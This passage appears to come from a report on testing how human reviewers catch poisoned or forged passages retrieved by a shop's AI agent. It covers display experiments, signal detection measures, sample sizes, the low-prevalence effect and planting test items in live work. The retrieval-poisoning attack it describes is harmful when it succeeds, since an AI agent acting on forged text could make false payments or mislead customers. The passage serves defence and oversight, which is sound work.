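Reviewers who do these checks need evidence that the sorter didn't use, such as an earlier version of the policy, because without it an insider's edit would look as normal to them as it did to the software. Sampled items should look like any other flagged item, because a reviewer who knows the software has already passed something may check it less carefully. For the same reason, the screen shouldn't put a "passed" badge on items that weren't sampled.

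Sampling is much weaker against an attack that needs to succeed only once. A page that causes a single $4,000 payment has a 5% chance of entering the sample, so large payments need a separate check even when every source passes.

It is also a slow way to show that the sorter works. To be 95% confident that fewer than one passed item in 500 is bad, the shop would need to sample about 1,500 passed items and find no bad ones, even if reviewers never missed a bad item. At seven per shift, that would take more than 200 shifts.

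## Testing whether the display works

To test the kitchenware shop's new review screen, the researchers run an experiment in which they plant harmless false passages, so they know the right decision for every item. The shop can't learn whether the screen works by waiting for attacks, because they are rare and often go unnoticed.

### Three displays and two time limits

The participants should be people who already review such requests and know the shop's departments. They work on a copy of the shop's software that can't send payments or emails. The planted passages contain false facts but no instructions to a model. The researchers write the agent's recommendations in advance so everyone sees the same words.

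Each participant uses one of three displays. The first shows only the text of the retrieved passages. The second adds a line beside each passage with its owner, location and date, and the third shows the same line only when the participant clicks. Everyone can open the full document, but the researchers remove its source details for the text-only group.

Half of the people using each display get 75 seconds per item and half get 180. By the earlier estimates, 75 seconds is enough to read an item and three of its five source lines, and 180 seconds is enough to read everything and open two documents. Each participant should stay in one of the resulting six groups, because people in the alien puzzles kept hurrying after the timers were removed, and someone who has used a source line will miss it when it disappears.

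Each participant reviews 60 items:

| Item contains | Number | Right decision | Mistakes to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 42 | Accept | Holding or reporting it |
| A fluent poisoned passage | 6 | Hold and report | Accepting it |
| A stale document | 6 | Use the current version | Accepting it, or reporting an attack |
| A sound but unfamiliar source | 6 | Hold and ask | Accepting without asking, or reporting an attack |

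The forgeries need to read well, because the annotators in *SilentRetrieval* could catch most clumsy ones from the text alone. A few extra forgeries with a normal owner and folder, as if planted by an insider, would make a useful control. The source line can't expose these, so if participants who see it flag more of them than participants who don't, the line has probably just made people more suspicious of everything.

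The unfamiliar sources let the experiment measure how often that suspicion leads reviewers to reject good text. If it counted only the poisoned text they caught, a reviewer who rejected everything would get the best score. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a collection of simulated company emails, each additional suspicious sign in a legitimate email cut the odds that people judged it correctly by about 32%. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, people who recognised more phishing emails tended to do worse on genuine ones (a correlation of −0.29).

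A result based on only six forgeries could depend on which six the researchers picked. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 university students and staff to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing. Three phishing emails with FedEx, Amazon and PayPal branding fooled most people, while two genuine emails looked so unprofessional that most people took them for phishing. It would be safer to write about 30 forgeries, show each participant a random six, and test every display with the full set.

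### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice when an AI system's answer is wrong. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). It also distinguishes trying to verify an answer from succeeding, because someone can check and still miss the error.

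Their table lists all 18 of its studies as examining reliance, six as also examining verification and two as also examining scepticism. No study examined all three. When a label changes people's decisions in one of these studies, we usually can't tell whether it made them more doubtful or only made checking easier.

Across the studies, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, since they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. These results give some support for using a specific note, such as "Customer Service owns the shop's other return policies", rather than a general reminder to be careful, but none of the 18 studies tested a note about a document's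 owner.

Making people more doubtful also did not always change their behaviour. In one study, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it without reducing the influence of particular false claims. Similarly, PaperTrail lowered trust but not the share of the draft that people kept. Satisfaction was also an unreliable guide to performance. People who used a language model to search for product information enjoyed it more than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

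The experiment should therefore record each stage separately:

| Stage | What to record | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism | "Did anything here need checking?", asked after the decision | She may have doubts and still pay |
| Attempted verification | Documents opened, second sources consulted, colleagues asked | The document may repeat the false figure |
| Successful verification | Whether she can name the false statement | She may know it is false and miss that the refund depends on it |
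| Reliance | Pay, refuse, hold or report | She may refuse for an unrelated reason |

Clicks would be a misleading measure in this comparison. One group has to click to see the owner, while another can read it without clicking, so the hidden display would seem to get more use. An eye tracker could show whether participants looked at the visible line, but not whether they understood it.

Questions can also change how participants behave. If the software asked "Who owned this passage?" after every item, participants would soon start reading the line just to answer it. The researchers should ask about scepticism after only a few items and save questions about the owner for the end.

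### Sensitivity and caution

A reviewer can raise her hit rate (the share of poisoned passages she flags) by getting better at recognising poison or by flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures, which statisticians call d′ ("d-prime") and c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the reviewer tells poisoned passages from sound ones. It is zero for someone who flags both equally often. The second, c, is caution, and a reviewer with a high value needs a lot of evidence before she flags anything. For this calculation, the researchers should compare the poisoned items with the ordinary ones and analyse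 the stale and unfamiliar ones separately, because holding some of those is the right decision.

In an invented example, reviewers with plenty of time flag 60% of the poisoned passages and 10% of the sound ones. Under a deadline, they flag 35% and 5%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Deadline | 35% | 5% | 1.26 | 1.02 |

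The deadline mainly made these reviewers less willing to flag passages, though it also made them slightly worse at telling the passages apart. The drop in willingness alone would have lowered the hit rate to about 40%, which accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points lost.

The remedy depends on which measure changed. A fall in sensitivity suggests reviewers need better information or more time to use it. A rise in caution may come from the workplace, because people can adjust their threshold to the payoffs for right and wrong answers, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. For example, if reviewers flag less because their manager counts completed requests, a clearer source line wouldn't help.

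Real deadlines may work differently from the invented one. Jones and colleagues gave some participants five minutes for all 36 emails and let the rest work at their own pace, which took most of them 10 to 15 minutes. Sensitivity, which measures the ability to tell good emails from bad, was 1.00 under time pressure and 1.19 without it, a modest loss that can't be put down to caution.

The formulas fail when a participant catches every poisoned passage or none, because z is then infinite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* by replacing 0% with 1/(2N) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items the percentage is based on. A participant who caught all six poisoned passages would count as having caught 92%. Individual scores based on so few items are rough, so the results are better read by group.

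### How many reviewers the experiment needs

A small experiment could easily miss a useful improvement. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of independent judgements needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two hit rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The researchers need 97 judgements of poisoned passages per group to tell a hit rate of 60% from one of 40%, and about 390 per group to tell 60% from 50%.

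Six judgements by one person are not independent, because a careful reviewer will tend to catch several forgeries and a careless one will miss several. The researchers have to multiply the sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of poisoned passages per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2 and each person judges six poisoned passages, the number of judgements needed per group doubles to 194. That requires 33 reviewers per group, or 198 across all six groups.

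Testing whether a deadline weakens the benefit of the source line is even harder. Suppose the line raises the hit rate from 40% to 60% with plenty of time, but only from 35% to 45% under a deadline. Detecting the difference between these improvements takes about 750 independent judgements in each of four groups. Few companies have that many reviewers. A company could run only the basic comparison, without the hidden display or the second time limit, or several companies could pool their reviewers.

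### Why laboratory results flatter the display

In the proposed experiment, one item in ten is poisoned, and the participants know they are being tested. At work, poisoned text might appear in only one request in 500. Research on searching images suggests that this lower rate alone could considerably reduce the share of poisoned items that reviewers catch.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

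Experience doesn't stop people from missing rare targets. The trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammography experts missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a test set where cancer was common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

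The evidence closest to document review comes from email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. They point out the paradox that better automatic filters make the remaining attacks rarer and so easier to miss. The same could happen when software sorts retrieved passages before review. But the study was small. The security company Kaspersky gives the sample as 33 students, and at 1% each student saw only three attacks.

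Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People became much more cautious about reporting a target, with a very large standardised difference of 1.80. Their sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, not significant). Effects tended to be larger in small studies than in large ones, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results, so the true shift in caution is probably smaller.

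If rarity at the shop raised caution from 0.51 to 1.02 and did not change sensitivity, a hit rate of 60% in the experiment would become about 40% at work. The drop may be smaller, because the shop's reviewer seldom gets feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In some studies where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they began to count more items as belonging to the rare category. Judging a document's source resembles that sorting at least as much as it resembles looking for a knife in a suitcase, so rarity could also lead her to flag more documents that are sound.

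People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) paired a role-playing study of 425 people with a deceptive test on another 488, who didn't know that the phishing email was part of an experiment. In the deceptive test, the click rate was 48.9% without a security warning and 37.2% with one, a weaker effect than in the role-play. However, researchers can deceive each person only once.

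The ranking of the three displays is more likely to carry over to the shop than the hit rates, since rarity would affect reviewers whichever display they used. To measure the hit rate there, the shop has to test reviewers while they work.

### Planting test items in live work

Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). When the screener spots it, the software notifies her that it was a test. Many countries require the software, and a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to take extra training.

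Test items may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Scattering 50 test displays among 250 real ones raised the hit rate on the real ones. When there were two kinds of target, however, the hit rate did not improve for the kind that never appeared in the test displays. At the shop, testing reviewers only with pages from warehouse accounts might not help them notice a stale policy or a lookalike domain, so the test items need to vary.

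The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, and in the experiment one display in six was a test. At that rate, 40 of the shop's 240 daily reviews would be tests. Two tests a day would take about four minutes and still measure performance, but might not improve it. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier method, bursts of frequent targets, did increase them. The shop should expect some extra false alarms, because an odd document owner is more ambiguous than a T, which is hard to mistake once seen. Including sound but unfamiliar sources among the tests would reveal these false alarms.

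The precautions below are based on how these systems work, and no published study appears to have tested them with retrieved text. The most important is to add the test passage to the review screen and never to the document store, so that no customer's question can retrieve the false policy. The airport software likewise alters only the image of the bag.

Fixed code should also check every approved item against a list of tests before it sends money or a message, and send nothing if it can't read the list. After the reviewer decides, the screen should tell her that the item was a test, or she might pass the false figure on to a colleague. One person in Customer Service also needs access to the list, so a reviewer who calls about a test item gets a quick answer.

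Test text can still escape if someone copies it into an email or an assistant saves it to memory. Each test passage should therefore contain a natural sentence that appears nowhere else in the company. Every night, software can search the document store, saved memories and outgoing answers for those sentences and delete any it finds.

Staff should know about the tests before they start. The shop can tell them roughly how often tests will appear, who will see the results and what happens after a miss, without revealing which items are tests. It should be slow to judge individuals. A reviewer who catches 60% of poisoned passages and gets four tests in a month has an 18% chance of catching none or only one, so bad luck alone could make her look incompetent about twice a year.

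Ten reviewers who each do two tests a day produce 100 judgements in a five-day week, but more weeks can't make up for having few people. If five reviewers use each display and ρ, the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer, is 0.2, each group's judgements will never be worth more than 25 independent ones. A small team should have everyone switch displays each week, so that each reviewer's results on one display can be compared with her results on the other.

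### Signs of failure in the logs

Between tests, the shop can look for trouble in its ordinary records, and decision times are the easiest place to start. A reviewer who approves an item with five source lines after 12 seconds can't have read them all, because they take about 25 seconds to read. The line count should leave out passages she has already seen that day. Long times prove little, because she may have taken a break. But if she spends no longer on items marked "unusual" than on the others, she is probably ignoring the mark.

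A shift in which a reviewer approves every item is another warning sign. If reviewers normally hold or refuse 3% of items, the chance of 240 approvals in a row is about one in 1,500. One such shift is a reason to talk to the reviewer. If the whole team stops holding items on the same day, someone should check whether the "hold" button still works.

The record itself may also be wrong. If the share of source lines reading "not recorded" jumps from 5% to 60% overnight, a software update has probably broken the connection to the document store. If thousands of documents suddenly share a date, someone has moved the files, or the software has started showing the indexing date instead of the modification date. The count should be of documents rather than passages, because one popular policy can supply half of a day's passages, all with the same date.
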